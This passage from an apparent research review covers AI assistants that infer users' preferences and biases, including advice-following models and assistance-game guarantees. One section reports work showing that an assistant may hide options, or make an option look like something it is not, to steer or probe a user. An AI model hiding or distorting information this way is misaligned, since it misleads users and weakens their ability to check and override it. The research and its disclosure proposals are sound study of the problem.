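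The observer cannot always infer her full preferences. Suppose she always picks laptop A. She has no regret whether A is the only laptop she likes or she likes all of them equally. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of her reward function must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. The observer therefore cannot tell whether she would be happy with B if A sold out.

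The observer can recover more if the learner's mistakes are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that approach her true rewards. The observer records how often she has picked each option and uses the rule to infer the differences between her rewards. At $\beta = 1$, long-run shares of 73% and 27% imply a difference of about 1. They prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if her estimates improve quickly enough and she keeps trying every option. The guarantee weakens as the rarest option gets rarer, so it is of little use for an option she almost never chooses.

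The assumption of no regret also excludes the people who most need help. The greedy learner who gave up on the better arm loses 0.3 in every round, so her average regret never approaches zero. An observer who copied her last action would recommend the worse arm indefinitely. The paper studies observers who can't intervene and leaves open what they could gain by acting through the person, as in the assistive bandit.

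### When an optimal assistant hides information

So far the assistant has helped by showing the person more. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person may sometimes do better by letting her see less. They call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. They identify three reasons for an assistant to take such an action.

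The assistant may have information that it can't pass on directly. In the paper's example, a person asks the assistant for a list of the available versions of some software. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs, and she doesn't. If it can only edit the list, its best policy is to remove the versions that won't work. The full list would be more informative by itself, but a person who knows how the assistant edits learns more from the short one. The paper proves that an assistant never has to reduce information, if information is measured by what the person can learn when she takes its whole policy into account. The assistant also doesn't need to remove anything if it knows nothing she doesn't, or if it can tell her which versions work.

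A second reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. If she picks whatever she likes best each time, her current choice won't reveal which type she prefers. The assistant can find out by making one of the two computers look like a graphics machine. But this gives her a false belief about her options, which is much harder to defend than shortening the list. Again, the reason disappears if she and the assistant can talk freely.

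The third reason is that she makes mistakes. For example, she might have to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can read a long manual and learn which setting is better and by how much, or read a short summary and learn only which is better. If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she earns an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. She earns less with the manual because she sometimes learns from it that the difference is small, and then she chooses more carelessly.

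A similar effect appears in the two-option example if θ is 3. Someone who chooses at once with $\beta = 1$ averages 5.93, and showing her B lowers this to 5.91, because a good B looks closer to A than an average B does. The loss is tiny, and it depends on taking the Boltzmann rule literally as a description of how people err. The manual might well be harder to read for reasons the rule doesn't include.

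Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The person saw one attribute of each product the assistant didn't hide, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some products. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only reduced the payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding. If the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

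An assistant might use the same approach to correct favourite-sampling by hiding the reviews of A. In the two-option example, she would then either inspect B and expect 6.3 or choose at once and expect 6, both better than 5.8. But showing her B would raise her expected payoff to 6.5 without hiding anything. Hiding A's reviews is harmless here only because they can't change her choice, and the assistant can't be sure of that unless it knows θ. If a good B were worth 12 to her, B would average 6.5, and finding out whether A was worth 5 or 7 would raise her expected payoff to 6.75 before the cost of looking.

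Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs from what the assistant lets her see. But most users don't know their assistant's policy. They suggest designing assistants to disclose when they interfere and to let users override the interference. For example, an assistant that lists laptops could state how many it left out and why, and include a button to show them.

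### Inferring biases while giving advice

An assistant may have to help someone with a new task before it has any data on her. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the assistant infers both what a person wants and how she is biased while advising her. At each step it suggests an action, she accepts or rejects it, and the assistant updates its probabilities for her possible preferences and biases. It chooses its suggestions partly to learn from her reaction.

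In the model, the person first picks an action by the Boltzmann rule. She then uses the same rule, with a separate rationality parameter $\beta_2$, to decide whether to switch to the suggested action. Both steps rely on her own estimates of how good each action is, which may be wrong. She therefore usually rejects bad advice, which limits the harm it does.

In one test, simulated people planned a day trip, choosing from 100 places to visit. About half had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. This bias restricts what people consider, so it is closer to biased sampling than most other biases are. Over 75 runs, from 18 interactions onwards, people with an assistant that advised them had better trips than people whose assistants learned their preferences and then planned for them. An assistant that could also change the plan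 directly was ahead from eight interactions onwards, partly because it could add places that anchored people would have refused to consider. Assistants that assumed everyone was anchored, or that nobody was, did worse than the one that inferred whether people were anchored.

In the other test, 20 simulated managers, who were optimistic or pessimistic about demand to varying degrees, managed the stock of a small business. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over knowing the true reward function earned 187.6. Advice therefore achieved nearly all of the possible improvement, but the simulated managers behaved exactly as the assistant's model predicted. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

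When someone hasn't looked at an option, telling them it has turned out well sways them more than just recommending it. Suppose the favourite-sampler has seen that A is worth 5, and the assistant suggests B, which has turned out well. She expects B to be worth 4, so with $\beta_2 = 1$ she switches only 27% of the time. If she knew B had turned out well, she would pick it 88% of the time. She might treat the suggestion as evidence that B is good, but only if she trusts the assistant to know what she likes.

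### Suggestions that people follow only sometimes

An assistant that recommends the best possible actions can leave people worse off than having no assistant. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with an example involving two decisions. Going left at the first decision earns a safe 0.5. Going right leads to the second, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the first decision. If she reached the second, she would choose at random.

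The best plan is to go right twice, so the assistant suggests that. She follows each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what she would have done alone. Her expected payoff is

$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

The first term comes from ignoring the first suggestion. The second comes from following both suggestions, because her random choice averages zero if she follows only the first. At $\alpha = 0.25$ she earns 0.44, less than she would have alone. The advice helps only if she follows it more than half the time. Otherwise the assistant should suggest going left.

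People could run into the same problem when searching. For example, an assistant might persuade a shopper to give up her current favourite, a decent laptop, for one that suits her only with the right accessories. She might then skip the page that explains which accessories to buy.

Dieckow and Murena prove that an assistant can avoid this harm if it knows what she does alone and how often she accepts suggestions. It can then plan for the times she is likely to ignore its suggestions, so that they never leave her worse off on average. When it doesn't know these things, it can estimate them from her reactions. In a simulated navigation task, when the user accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that made these estimates performed about as well as one that already had the information. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often she would accept. In another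 test, where she became less willing to listen over time, the assistant learned to stay silent until a suggestion really mattered. All the tests used a toy environment with simulated users.

### Guarantees for assistants with informed users

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms with performance guarantees for assistance games that last many rounds. In each round the person acts first and the assistant responds, and her preferences may change between rounds. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithms earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer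 science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

These guarantees require a person who observes her current preferences at the start of each round, can work out afterwards what any other pair of actions would have earned, and follows an algorithm designed for her side of the game. A favourite-sampler doesn't meet these conditions, because she can't work out what she would have earned from an option she has never looked at. The assistant also has more information than in the assistive bandit, because it sees the reward after each round.
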